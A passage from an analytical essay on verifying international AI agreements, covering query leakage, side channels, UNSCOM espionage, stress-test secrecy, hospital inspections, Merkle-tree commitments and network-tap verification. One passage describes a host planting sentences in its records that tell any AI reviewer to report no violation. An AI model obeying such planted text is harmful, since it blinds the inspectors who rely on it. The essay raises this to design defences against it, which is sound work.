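A combined verdict of "fail" doesn't show which check failed, so the inspector doesn't know where to look next and the host doesn't know what to explain. Combining checks also makes false alarms more likely. If each of ten checks wrongly fails an honest host 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the combined verdict fails that host about 40% of the time. The parties could release the ten separate answers only when the combined verdict is "fail". The inspector could still learn ten bits in the worst case, but a passing host would reveal only that it had passed every check.

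All this assumes that the inspector sees only the answer. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a query that always returns zero, but takes an hour if a certain person's record contains something embarrassing and less than a second otherwise. The running time reveals the secret, and a refusal to run a query for lack of privacy budget can reveal one too. Their system, Fuzz, calculates how much of the budget each query will use without looking at the data. It also processes every record in a fixed time, substituting a default value if the computation takes too long. The fixed time makes queries slower. Other researchers later got past Fuzz's defences with arithmetic that takes longer on extremely small numbers, and *Are We There Yet?* (2021) describes a leak from the time a system takes to generate its noise.

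An inspection could avoid much of this by releasing every answer at a fixed hour, long after the script has finished. That would not be enough against an inspector in the building who can measure the machine's power use. Haeberlen and colleagues assume an attacker who can reach the machine only through a network.

### The case for agreeing everything in advance

Limits on output protect large secrets but do little to protect short ones. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so no one will extract them through a monthly pass/fail result. But whether a lab uses method X in its largest runs is a one-bit secret, which a single result can reveal. To prevent that theft, someone has to look at what the script tests.

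This seems the best argument for letting the host read every script and approve every output. The host can also run the script on its own records before a foreign government sees the result. It may find that an innocent clerical habit triggers the check, or that the running time depends on something confidential. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this position for monitoring hardware. It focuses on methods that could keep models, data and code confidential, and proposes devices that both sides have vetted. Full prior agreement would extend that vetting to software.

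Reading a script helps only if the reader understands it. PINQ and Airavat let analysts write queries as code, and *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* (2021) points out that this gives an attacker an enormous range of possible programs to exploit. A short script with four conditions is easy to check by hand, but a large program that uses an AI model to review code is harder to check because its behaviour may depend on text in the records. Agreeing on scripts in advance also lets a cheating host prepare, and it exposes the inspector's secrets.

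### What a script tells the host

Suppose a script counts the jobs launched from one engineer's account between 2 and 4 a.m. on 12 March. From reading it, the lab learns that the inspector suspects something about that night. If only five people knew about the suspicious job, the lab also has a short list of possible informants. A more general script could hide the suspicion, but it would return more information about the lab's other work.

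Others who query private data also worry about revealing their questions. Dwork, Naor and Vadhan (2012), in *The Privacy of the Analyst and the Power of the State*, mention the risks of embarrassment, persecution, leaks to competitors and, in police work, tipping off criminals. They also found a conflict between protecting the data and protecting the questions. To answer very large numbers of counting queries privately, a system has to coordinate its answers, so one analyst's answers may reveal what another asked.

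Dwork and colleagues designed a system that protects both, but with larger errors. Leaving aside constants and slowly growing factors, the error as a share of the database rises from about 1/√n to 1/n^(1/4). For 200,000 records, that is an increase from 0.2% to nearly 5%. Their design hides analysts' questions from other analysts and relies on a trustworthy party to hold the data. In an inspection, that party is the host, and the inspector wants to hide the questions from the host.

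### UNSCOM in Iraq

Information leaked in both directions during the United Nations inspections in Iraq in the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Its inspectors had the right to visit any site without notice, so the choice of site mattered in much the same way as the choice of query.

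Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, writes in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that teams took roundabout routes to suspect sites so that their Iraqi escorts would not learn the target until the last moment. Iraq tried hard to learn it sooner. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*, Iraqi agents bugged inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and placed spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad operation. They also targeted inspectors in Bahrain and at UN headquarters in New York. In several cases, satellite intelligence showed officials moving forbidden items out the back door while inspectors entered through the front.

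Iraq also adjusted its story to what the inspectors seemed to know. Tucker writes that the authorities tried to gauge this knowledge and then left undetected facilities and programmes out of their declarations, which increasingly resembled Western intelligence assessments. Early on, for example, Iraq said that only 10 scientists had worked on its biological weapons programme. UNSCOM noticed that the list had no middle managers between the senior officials and the technical staff, and eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part. A lab could respond to revealing queries in the same way, by admitting only what it can infer the inspector has already found.

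Some officials in the governments supplying intelligence to UNSCOM were reluctant at first to share material that might expose their sources and methods. Even later, UNSCOM could use classified satellite photographs only to brief the executive chairman's office and chief inspectors, and its analysts could not keep copies.

Iraq had reason to suspect the inspectors too. Scott Ritter, a leading UNSCOM inspector, obtained scanners from Israeli intelligence to listen to Iraqi security units, and officials told TIME that inspectors had carried them around the country in backpacks. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a separate operation, which the Washington Post reported in March 1999, citing US officials. In 1996, American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. They reportedly hid antennas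 in it to intercept Iraqi military communications, without UNSCOM's knowledge and for purposes outside its mandate. The White House and the State Department would not comment directly. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and the commission's current and former heads denied knowing about any such operation.

If the report is right, Iraq could have examined the cameras' official purpose closely and still missed the espionage. The inspectorate's leaders apparently did not know about it, so their good faith would not have protected Iraq. A lab faces a similar danger if an approved script runs in a sealed environment that contains a hidden transmitter or extra software, so a host has reason to examine the environment as well as the script.

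A UN review panel later recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. But UNSCOM is an extreme precedent, because the Security Council imposed it on a defeated country. Tucker considers it far more intrusive than any regime that states could negotiate. A state that joined an AI agreement voluntarily could leave if it caught the inspectors spying.

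### Letting inspectors see nearly everything

Choussat and Khoja, two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, would accept much of this leakage. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could also question employees and direct AI agents to search the files for violations.

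Choussat and Khoja's proposal has advantages over a short list of scripts. A lab would have to keep its logs, messages, code and employees' accounts consistent with one another, and inspectors could follow up a discrepancy at once. It also needs no new privacy technology. But inspectors could still reveal what they are looking for. Choussat and Khoja suggest using the monitoring systems that companies already run, and a company that runs the system may be able to see which files the inspectors open.

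Choussat and Khoja answer the objection that inspectors would steal trade secrets by arguing that states can steal them anyway. Employees change jobs, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on company chat. Governments can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware. On this view, a state that refused inspection would still soon lose its secrets.

Scher agrees that company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state, but notes that the secrets a state has stolen may lag behind the frontier. A spy with access to one engineer's files learns what that engineer is working on, perhaps months late, but a whole-lab inspector could read about any project on the day it succeeds and have AI agents pick out the most valuable parts. The fact that a state can steal some secrets therefore does not show that it already has nearly all of them.

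Some algorithmic secrets are short enough to memorise in a minute, such as a 100-character instruction (800 bits as ordinary text). Read-only access can help protect a model's weights if it prevents copying, but it can't stop someone from remembering an idea. This partly supports Choussat and Khoja, because a departing employee can leave with the same secret, and strict limits on inspection answers would not prevent that. However, inspectors with broad access could take away hundreds of such ideas without copying a file, and those ideas could help a secret project in their own country. Choussat and Khoja would guard against hidden projects by tracking chips, but some useful research needs very few chips.

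The losses would also be unequal. The country with the better methods would give away more than it received, and its companies would worry about commercial rivals too, who have fewer means of stealing secrets than a government does. Arms inspectors have used a compromise called managed access, in which the host may shield sensitive items unrelated to the inspection.

Labs already leak, so the theft argument is strong against anyone who demands that inspections leak nothing. Whether it justifies nearly unlimited access depends on how far the stolen knowledge lags behind the labs' current work, which neither Choussat and Khoja nor Scher estimates. If the lag is a few weeks, the leading country would lose little from whole-lab inspection, but if it is a year, the country would lose most of its advantage in methods on the day the inspectors arrived.

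## When keeping a check secret helps and when it hurts

Secrecy can also hurt an honest lab. Suppose the agreement requires human sign-off for large training jobs but lets AI agents start evaluations of any size. Some evaluations include a short training run, and the lab doesn't know how the inspector's script classifies them. If a wrong guess could lead to a finding of breach, the lab may skip these evaluations even though the agreement allows them. Or it may run them in good faith and fail a standard nobody explained to it.

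Economists have studied this problem in banking. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve has run stress tests, which project how much capital, the money that absorbs losses, large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. For years, it described its test models only in broad terms. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) asked whether a regulator should show banks its model before the test.

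### How secrecy changes a bank's choice

In their analysis, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows the risky asset's value in a crisis, ω. The regulator sees only s, a noisy signal of ω that represents the output of the regulator's model. The bank gains u(ω) from the risky asset and prefers it whatever ω is, but society benefits only if ω is at least a threshold ω₀.

A bank that chooses the safe asset always passes. A bank that chooses the risky one passes if s reaches a threshold, which the bank knows. If it fails, it has to switch to the safe asset and bears a cost c. Let p be the bank's estimate of its chance of passing. It takes the risky asset if

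p × u(ω) − (1 − p) × c ≥ 0, which is the same as p ≥ c / (u(ω) + c).

If the regulator reveals s, p is either 1 or 0. In the model, the bank then games the test by taking the risky asset whenever the signal is a pass, even if it knows that the asset would do badly in a crisis. If the regulator keeps s secret, p depends on ω, because a better asset is more likely to produce a passing signal. The bank then takes the risky asset only when ω is above a cutoff, so what it knows about the asset makes it more careful.

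That cutoff rises as the test gets harder and as failing it costs the bank more. Once the cutoff exceeds ω₀, the bank starts turning down investments that would benefit society. Leitner and Williams cite Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino (2016), whose study suggests that uncertainty about mortgage regulation led banks to lend less. This supports the idea that uncertainty makes firms cautious, although the study concerned an unsettled rule, not a secret test of a known one.

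The better policy depends on whether the regulator can adjust the threshold. If it can't, disclosure is better when secrecy would make the bank too cautious. If it can, Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is always better than full disclosure, because the regulator can keep its signal secret and make the test easier until the bank stops avoiding good investments.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented, in the spirit of the model. A lab could start 100 research projects, of which 60 are harmless and 40 defeat the purpose of the agreement. The lab knows which are which and gains 10 from every project it completes. The inspector's script rates each project high, medium or low:

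- harmless projects have a 50% chance of a high rating, 40% of a medium one and 10% of a low one;
- harmful projects have a 10% chance of a high rating, 40% of a medium one and 50% of a low one.

A strict check passes only high ratings, and a lenient one passes medium ratings too. The inspector stops every project that fails, and the lab loses 30 for each one. The lab therefore starts a project only if its chance of passing is at least 30/40, or 75%. For the parties to the agreement, a completed harmless project counts as +1 and a completed harmful one as −2.

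If the inspector discloses the script, the lab can run it on its own plans and start the ones that pass. Under the strict check, the lab completes 30 harmless projects and 4 harmful ones, for a score of 22. Under the lenient check, it completes 54 harmless projects and 20 harmful ones, for a score of 14.

If the script is secret and strict, even a harmless project has only a 50% chance of passing, so the lab starts nothing and the score is zero. If the script is secret and lenient, harmless projects have a 90% chance of passing and harmful ones 50%, so the lab starts only the harmless ones. 54 of them pass, which gives a score of 54. An inspector who must use the strict check should therefore disclose it, while one who can relax the check should do so and keep it secret.

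The result changes if the lab loses only 9 from a failure. The lab then needs a 47% chance of passing, so under the secret lenient check it starts the harmful projects as well. The inspector can do better by telling the lab which projects rate high and saying nothing about the others. The lab then starts all 34 projects with a high rating, including 4 harmful ones. Among the rest, a harmless project has an 80% chance of passing and a harmful one has a 44% chance, so the lab starts only the harmless ones. It completes 54 harmless and 4 harmful projects, for a score of 46.

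| Arrangement | Score if a failure costs the lab 30 | Score if it costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict check, disclosed | 22 | 22 |
| Lenient check, disclosed | 14 | 14 |
| Strict check, secret | 0 | 30 |
| Lenient check, secret | 54 | 14 |
| Lenient check, only high ratings disclosed | 46 | 46 |

Leitner and Williams reach the same conclusion more generally. When the regulator can set the threshold, the best simple policy is to reveal either nothing or only that a signal is well above the pass mark. In the version published in the Journal of Finance, Leitner and Williams (2023) mention that some disclosure can be better when banks have a high appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls do little damage.

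Partial disclosure depends on the inspector keeping its promise to disclose. In the example, the inspector would be tempted to withhold a high rating, because a lab that learns of a high rating goes ahead even with a harmful project. If the inspector can't bind itself, its only realistic options may be to tell the lab everything or nothing.

Secrecy also does worse than disclosure when one threshold has to suit very different hosts. Suppose half the labs couldn't survive a single failure and the other half don't mind failing. Under a secret strict check, the first half start nothing and the second half start everything, for an average score of 11. Disclosing the check raises the average to 22. Leitner and Williams prove a similar result for banks whose costs of failure differ widely, provided disclosure works well enough to begin with.

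The banking model leaves out falsified records. A bank can choose its asset to suit the test but can't change the signal. If the lab in the example could edit the fields the script reads, it could get all 100 projects through a disclosed check, and the score would fall to −20. An inspector who relies on the host's own records therefore has a stronger reason for secrecy than the model implies.

### Announcing what the inspector will check

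A regulator that can monitor only a few of a firm's actions has to decide whether to announce which ones it will monitor. A teacher who can't test the whole syllabus faces the same choice about exam questions. Leitner and Williams summarise Lazear (2006) as showing that announcing what will be checked can be better if people do not respond much to penalties.

An invented case illustrates why. A lab has ten duties that cost 5 each to carry out, and the inspector can check only one. If the penalty for neglecting the checked duty is 20 and the choice is secret, the average penalty for neglecting any one duty is 2. That is less than the cost of carrying it out, so the lab neglects all ten. If the inspector announces the choice, the lab carries out that duty. With a penalty of 100, the average penalty rises to 10, so the lab carries out all ten duties if the choice is secret but only the announced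 one if it isn't.

Weak penalties therefore favour disclosure. That could matter for an international agreement, whose members may find it hard to punish a powerful state. But announcing a check secures compliance only with the duty being checked, so disclosure makes most sense when one duty matters far more than the others.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied deliberately opaque incentives in a model where an employee has several tasks and knows more about them than the employer does. Leitner and Williams report that the employer can sometimes gain by choosing at random between two pay schemes. The employee then has a reason to work on both tasks, whereas a known scheme might reward one and encourage neglect of the other. The case for disclosure is stronger when the employer cares mainly about one task, because the benefit of randomizing is then small, or when the employee dislikes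 risk, because the uncertainty is then a burden. Similarly, a lab that doesn't know whether the inspector will examine sign-offs or transcripts has a reason to keep both honest.

### Giving a range instead of an exact answer

Matsuno (2025), in *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, studies an auditor who can reject a company's accounts but can't write them. The auditor knows the right value for an asset, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 9. The manager doesn't know this value and wants to report the highest figure the auditor will accept. If the auditor accepts the report, the auditor's loss is the square of the gap between the reported figure and the right value. If the auditor rejects it, the loss is 1, so the auditor accepts any figure within 1 of the right value.

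If the auditor reveals nothing about the right value, the manager's best gamble is to report 8. The auditor has to reject that report unless the right value is at least 7, and the average loss is 5/6. If the auditor gives the exact value, the manager always adds 1 to it, and the loss is always 1. If the auditor says only whether the value lies between 1 and 2, 2 and 5, or 5 and 9, the manager reports 2, 4 or 8 respectively, and the average loss falls to 7/12. Equal ranges work best. With five equal ranges, the auditor never has to reject a report, and the average loss is about 0.25.

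In this example, exact disclosure is never better than silence. Vague disclosure helps if the manager would otherwise guess far from the right value. Matsuno also applies the idea to stress tests and environmental regulation. The manager in the model has no private knowledge, but a host does, so the result fits best when the host is unsure what the inspector will tolerate.

Keeping the exact pass threshold secret helps in the running example, where a cheating host could treat a known threshold of 20 violations as a quota. If the inspector says only that the threshold is between 10 and 30, a cheating host has to stop at 10 to be safe. An honest lab that makes five clerical mistakes a quarter still knows it will pass.

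Matsuno assumes the auditor's statements are true, reasoning that regulators may punish auditors who mislead their clients. An international inspector would need a similar constraint, perhaps a third party that holds the exact figure.

### The Federal Reserve opens its stress tests

The Fed has been moving towards disclosure, despite its own officials' warnings about gaming. In 2016, Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, said full disclosure would let banks adjust their portfolios to the model and take risks in areas it captured badly. In 2019, the Fed began to publish some equations and show how its models treated hypothetical loans, but kept part of the method secret.

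The Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio trade groups sued the Fed over its stress tests on 24 December 2024. They wanted the Fed to open the tests' design to public comment but did not ask the court to abolish the tests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* (2024). In their complaint, quoted by Banking Dive, they said the models were "adopted in secret" and led to "vacillating and unexplained requirements". A judge paused the case at both sides' request after the Fed began changing its approach. In October 2025 the two sides asked for a longer pause, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Plaintiffs, Fed seek extension of court stay in stress test lawsuit* (2025).

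That month, the Fed's board voted 6 to 1 to seek comment on a proposed rule to publish the models for the first time, GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports. The proposal covered equations, variables, assumptions and the reasons for them, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, regretted that the board had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable.

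Governor Michael Barr, who cast the vote against, listed ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimated, make their balance sheets look safer for the test, and use temporary hedges that they could not maintain in a real crisis. Banks might also neglect their own risk models and crowd into the same favourably treated assets, a danger Barr called a "model monoculture". Public comment could push requirements steadily down, since banks would object to any feature that raised them and keep quiet about features that understated risk.

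Barr also noted that the Fed couldn't undo the disclosure if it turned out to be a mistake, unless the models later changed substantially. Because disclosure is harder to reverse than secrecy, inspectors have a good reason to disclose in stages. An inspector who has shown a host a script can write a new one, but the host will still know something about how the inspector looks for violations.

In his dissent, Barr calculated that new credit, market and operational risk models would have projected about $115 billion more capital in the 2024 or 2025 test than the existing ones. This figure measures the effect of changing the models, which the Fed proposed along with disclosure, and not the effect of gaming. Barr complained that the Fed had acknowledged in the proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate its effect on capital.

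GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes supervisors as replying that regular examinations can guard against gaming. Examiners would watch for changes in each bank's portfolio and make sure that its capital and controls matched its risks. On this view, the Fed can safely publish one check because it has another that banks can't prepare for as easily.

In February 2026, the board decided to keep banks' existing stress capital buffers, the extra capital that the test requires, until 2027. By then the Fed could calculate new ones with models that took public comments into account, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. Barr (2026) dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objecting that the buffers were out of date and that recent model changes had made the test milder.

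The Fed still ran the 2026 test, on 32 large banks. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that their combined capital fell by less than in any test since a 2020 reform. The milder models could explain the smaller fall, and the banks had less to gain from gaming a test that would not change their buffers, so the result is not proof of gaming.

*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6 to 1. The Fed will now invite comments every year on the scenarios and on important model changes. From 2028, it will base each bank's buffer on the average of two years' results. According to the Chinese-language news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by 鲍, the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly volatility of capital requirements without materially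 changing their overall level. Bank groups welcomed the rules, saying they would help banks plan. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, argued that the stress tests are increasingly hollow and that the Fed should stop using them to set capital and instead use them flexibly to find weaknesses.

The dispute shows that secrecy can lose political and legal support even when a regulator has a plausible reason for it. It's too early to tell how much banks will exploit the published models, because the new buffers will arrive in 2027 at the earliest.

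### Surprise visits to Danish hospitals

A Danish trial found no advantage in keeping the timing of inspections secret, even though a surprise visit gives the host less time to prepare. Denmark accredits its public hospitals through periodic surveys, and it used to announce the dates in advance. For *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) invited every public hospital to join a randomised comparison. Of these, 23 (77%) agreed, including 15 general, 5 psychiatric and 3 university hospitals. The researchers assigned 12 to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones.

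The surveyors used a shortened set of the national standards and performance indicators. According to the trial's registration in Veeva's *Unannounced periodic surveys on public hospitals*, the researchers expected the surprise surveys to find less compliance. But Ehlers and colleagues found no difference between the groups in adherence to the indicators.

This trial provides the best direct evidence on surprise inspections, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the announced hospitals started out better or worse. But a trial with 23 hospitals could easily miss a moderate difference. The hospitals had also volunteered, so those in the unannounced group presumably knew that a visit might come. And the trial kept only the date secret, so hospitals that knew the standards could still prepare for them. Even with notice, a hospital can't quickly rebuild a ward or retrain its staff.

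Hospitals seem to prepare for announced visits. In *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*, one hospital's performance rose sharply before its accreditation survey and dropped immediately afterwards. After the survey, the trend worsened significantly for 48% of the measures and improved for 4%. The study suggests that unannounced surveys might help hospitals maintain their standards. However, it covered only one hospital, and many of the measures were already high before the survey, which left little room for improvement.

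The two findings are compatible. Preparation can improve a hospital for a few months without hiding the defects that the Danish surveyors were looking for. Surprise might also improve everyday conduct without helping surveyors find more problems. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* points out that the Danish trial didn't examine the effect of surprise on safety culture. Australia later made short-notice assessments (for example, with 48 hours' warning) mandatory for all its hospitals.

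### From banks and hospitals to AI labs

Like other honest hosts, an AI lab that faces a heavy penalty and doesn't know exactly what is forbidden will probably avoid some permitted work too. How much harm this does depends on which work the lab gives up. In banking, society is worse off for the lost loans. Supporters of a research restriction may not mind if a lab abandons some permitted work on making models more capable, so they could accept more secrecy than a bank regulator would. But they should object if the lab abandons safety evaluations because those resemble forbidden training. States may also refuse to sign an agreement that makes permitted work risky.

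The argument for making a secret test easier applies only partly to inspections of labs. An inspector can safely overlook a few missing signatures, but leniency is dangerous if a single large training job could defeat the agreement. Inspectors would also have to apply the same standard to labs of very different sizes, and in Leitner and Williams's model that condition favours disclosure.

The Fed can rely on regular examinations because its examiners have legal authority over the banks and can look beyond the stress test. An international inspector who disclosed every script might have no second check of that kind. The Danish result comes from hospitals that had little reason to conceal deliberate violations and could not easily change their condition overnight. It is a reason not to assume that a secret date is enough, but it is weak evidence about whether keeping the query text secret helps.

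An honest lab mainly needs to know what is allowed, and the inspector can explain that without revealing the script it uses to look for violations. For example, the parties could agree that an evaluation with less than an hour of training does not count as a training job. A lab could also ask for a ruling before it starts an unusual project.

A failed secret check could also open an inquiry instead of counting as a breach. Suppose that, in the worked example, an honest lab could clear a harmless project at a cost of 5, while a failed harmful project still cost 30. Under the secret strict check, the lab would start no harmful projects but all 60 harmless ones, because even one that failed at first would bring a net gain of 5 once the inquiry cleared it. If the inquiry always reached the right answer, all 60 would go ahead, for a score of 60, which is higher than any in the table.

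Real inquiries are sometimes wrong, and an honest lab might have to reveal confidential work to clear itself. The lab would also need records that date from the time of the disputed job and that the inspector has reason to trust.

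## Fixing the records before the queries are known

HealthSouth's staff could rewrite their lists of assets because the auditors asked their questions before collecting the lists. An inspection can reverse that order. The host first gives the inspector a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of its records that hides their contents but exposes any later change. The inspector reveals the queries only after receiving the commitment. The host can still check each script for espionage before it runs, but can no longer change the records the script will examine without being detected.

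Fixing the records before the queries are known protects only records that already exist. If the host reads a script in April, that script is a disclosed query for every record the host writes from then on, so an inspector who reuses it loses much of the benefit.

### Hashing one record

Commitments usually rely on a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a very different one. A good hash function makes it impractical to recover a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash. For SHA-256, finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts.

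Job records are so predictable that a hash alone may not hide them. Suppose the inspector can guess everything in a record except which of 500 people or agents launched the job and in which minute of the day. That leaves 720,000 possible records, and a computer can hash them all and find the match in about a second. The lab prevents this by adding a long random string to each record before hashing it, and keeping the string with the record.

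### A Merkle tree over 200,000 jobs

The lab could hash the whole log as a single file, but to prove that one record was unchanged it would then have to reveal all 200,000. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids this:

1. The lab hashes each record with its random string, then adds blank entries to bring the total to 262,144, which is 2 to the power of 18.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 131,072.
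3. It repeats this until, after 18 rounds, a single hash remains. This is the root.
4. It sends the root and the number of records to the inspector.

To open job 48,213, the lab hands over that record, its random string and 18 other hashes, one from each level of the tree. The 18 hashes total 576 bytes. The inspector hashes the record, joins the result to the first of the 18 hashes, hashes the pair, and continues up the tree. If the last result equals the root, the record is the one the lab committed to. The inspector learns nothing about the contents of the other 199,999 records.

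Suppose that job 48,213 had an empty sign-off field, and the lab fills in an engineer's name after reading the script. The record's hash changes, and so does every hash above it, so the last result no longer matches the root. The inspector can tell that the record has changed but not what it originally contained. The agreement therefore has to count a missing or altered record as a failed check. Otherwise the lab could avoid failing a check by altering the record or claiming to have lost it.

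The four-condition script reads the whole log, so the sealed environment would first recompute the root from all the records. That takes about half a million hashes, or roughly a second on an ordinary computer. The script runs only if the root matches, so the lab also can't delete a record before the count.

### How soon the host has to commit

A lab that commits to its records once a quarter has up to three months to revise them with hindsight. Committing daily would cut that to a day at most, with each root covering about 2,200 jobs. The inspector should accept only one root per day, because a lab that submitted several versions of its log could later open whichever one suited it.

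Honest labs also need to correct mistakes. They can add a new entry that points to the old one, so that both stay in the log. If a lab regularly adds missing sign-offs weeks after the jobs ran, the inspector has reason to ask why.

The same method works for other material. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a lab's software code that inspectors could audit later. The inspector can also commit to the scripts, and this would prove to the host that nobody rewrote them after seeing the records.

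### Capturing evidence from the network

A Merkle tree protects whatever log the lab chose to write. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes committing instead to the data that passes through the network cables of the lab's AI servers, which the lab has less freedom to invent. Cankaya, who works at the same institute as Scher, describes the 2026 paper as a working draft and invites readers to find its mistakes. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the host and the inspector are hostile states working with their own companies.

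The system would work as follows:

1. A tap, a simple device that nobody can reprogram, sits on the cable and hashes groups of data packets without interpreting them.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so the host and the inspector receive identical copies. The host recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The host keeps the traffic itself, or the means to reproduce it exactly. It can also write a manifest stating which hashes belong to which files or requests.
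4. Later, the inspector challenges a random selection of hashes. The host feeds the matching traffic into an air-gapped evaluation environment in its own data centre, meaning one with no connection to the outside except a few tightly controlled links.
5. At least three computers there, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party, check the traffic against the hashes. They then rerun the computation that the host says took place and screen it for violations.
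6. If the computers agree, an answer in a format settled beforehand goes to both sides. It might list only the challenged hashes if all is well, or point to the hashes of the suspicious data if not.

The taps don't send the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. The environment needs several computers because neither side can fully trust the other's chips. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering only the chemical impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

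If the computers disagree, no answer is released and an investigation begins. But a rigged device could cause disagreements on purpose and leak one bit each time, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how many disagreements they will tolerate.

In the running example, the taps might reveal an agent that launched a job under an engineer's name. Cankaya expects the taps to record remote logins, job-scheduling traffic, and model inputs and outputs. The captured traffic may therefore include the agent's command even if the job log lists the engineer. The host would have to supply the keys to any encrypted sessions.

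### Who writes the screening software

Cankaya leaves the screening software and its criteria open. The environment can run arbitrary programs, including AI agents that act as inspectors, and it can receive new ones at any time. Inspectors could therefore re-examine old traffic with better software. A cheating host would have to guess, while generating the traffic, what programs written years later would detect.

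The host could apparently see each program by the time it runs. Everything either side sends in goes to all the computers, including the host's, and the host can monitor the inspector's incoming link. Cankaya also mentions that a simple device could check that both sides have signed code before anyone uses it, which would amount to host approval. The draft leaves open how code should enter the environment securely. As it stands, the design relies on showing the host the query late and doesn't require keeping it secret permanently.

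Once the records are fixed, a host whose approval is required can try each proposed program on them and refuse to sign the ones it would fail. The parties would therefore have to agree on any grounds for rejecting programs before the records are fixed, and a third party should probably rule on disputes.

A host could also prepare its records to mislead an AI reviewer without having seen the reviewer's instructions, for instance by planting sentences that tell any AI reading them to report no violation. The commitment would then preserve the planted text along with the rest of the records. Cankaya lists resistance to such attacks among the unsolved problems.

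A reader also objected, in the comments on the forum version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, that rerunning a computation exactly is much more demanding than it sounds, because a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software prevents an exact match. Labs might respond by moving their work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that running a finished model is normally reproducible under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this but still expected training to be much harder to reproduce. The rule in the running example is about training.

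The same commenter thought that a cheating host could hide among false alarms, because human inspectors will learn to dismiss the AI inspectors' flags if these often fall on innocent work. Cankaya's draft also recognises this danger. A mismatch could come from cheating, a faulty program or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit, and an agreement that treated every mismatch as a breach would soon collapse. The draft calls for tests to find the typical false alarms and an agreed procedure to investigate the rest, but it leaves that procedure to others. This seems a more serious gap than the engineering gaps, since a host that can blame every failure on a malfunction has little reason to fear a challenge.

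### Nuclear mailboxes

The complete system exists only as a design, but inspectors of nuclear plants have used the same order of events for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. At some plants, the operator enters each day's receipts, production and shipments into a "mailbox", such as a secure, tamper-resistant computer. The operator also agrees to keep the declared items on site for a set period (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006, *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*). Inspectors arrive at random times, open the mailbox and compare that day's declarations with the items.

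*Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes a six-month trial at a Westinghouse fuel plant in 1993. Staff declared uranium cylinders and finished fuel assemblies daily. IAEA inspectors visited eight times without warning, mostly straight from Canada, where the agency has a regional office. The operator had to declare every item before knowing whether anyone would check it, so the inspectors could draw statistical conclusions about items that had arrived while they were away. The trial tested only feasibility, so it is not evidence that the procedure would catch a determined cheat.

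Holding items back is expensive for a factory. For a model enrichment plant, Boyer and colleagues sought a 50% chance of detecting the diversion of 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. With six inspections a year, the operator would have to hold cylinders for 32 days, while 14 inspections would reduce this to 14 days. They considered 10 to 14 inspections a reasonable compromise. An AI lab could keep its job log for years at almost no cost, although storing all its network traffic would be more burdensome.

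### New START

It is harder to keep missiles unchanged before an inspection than to keep ledgers unchanged. New START, a US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, limited long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year, including up to 10 short-notice visits to bases with deployed launchers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). On these visits, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads, which was meant to deter either side from loading more than it had declared.

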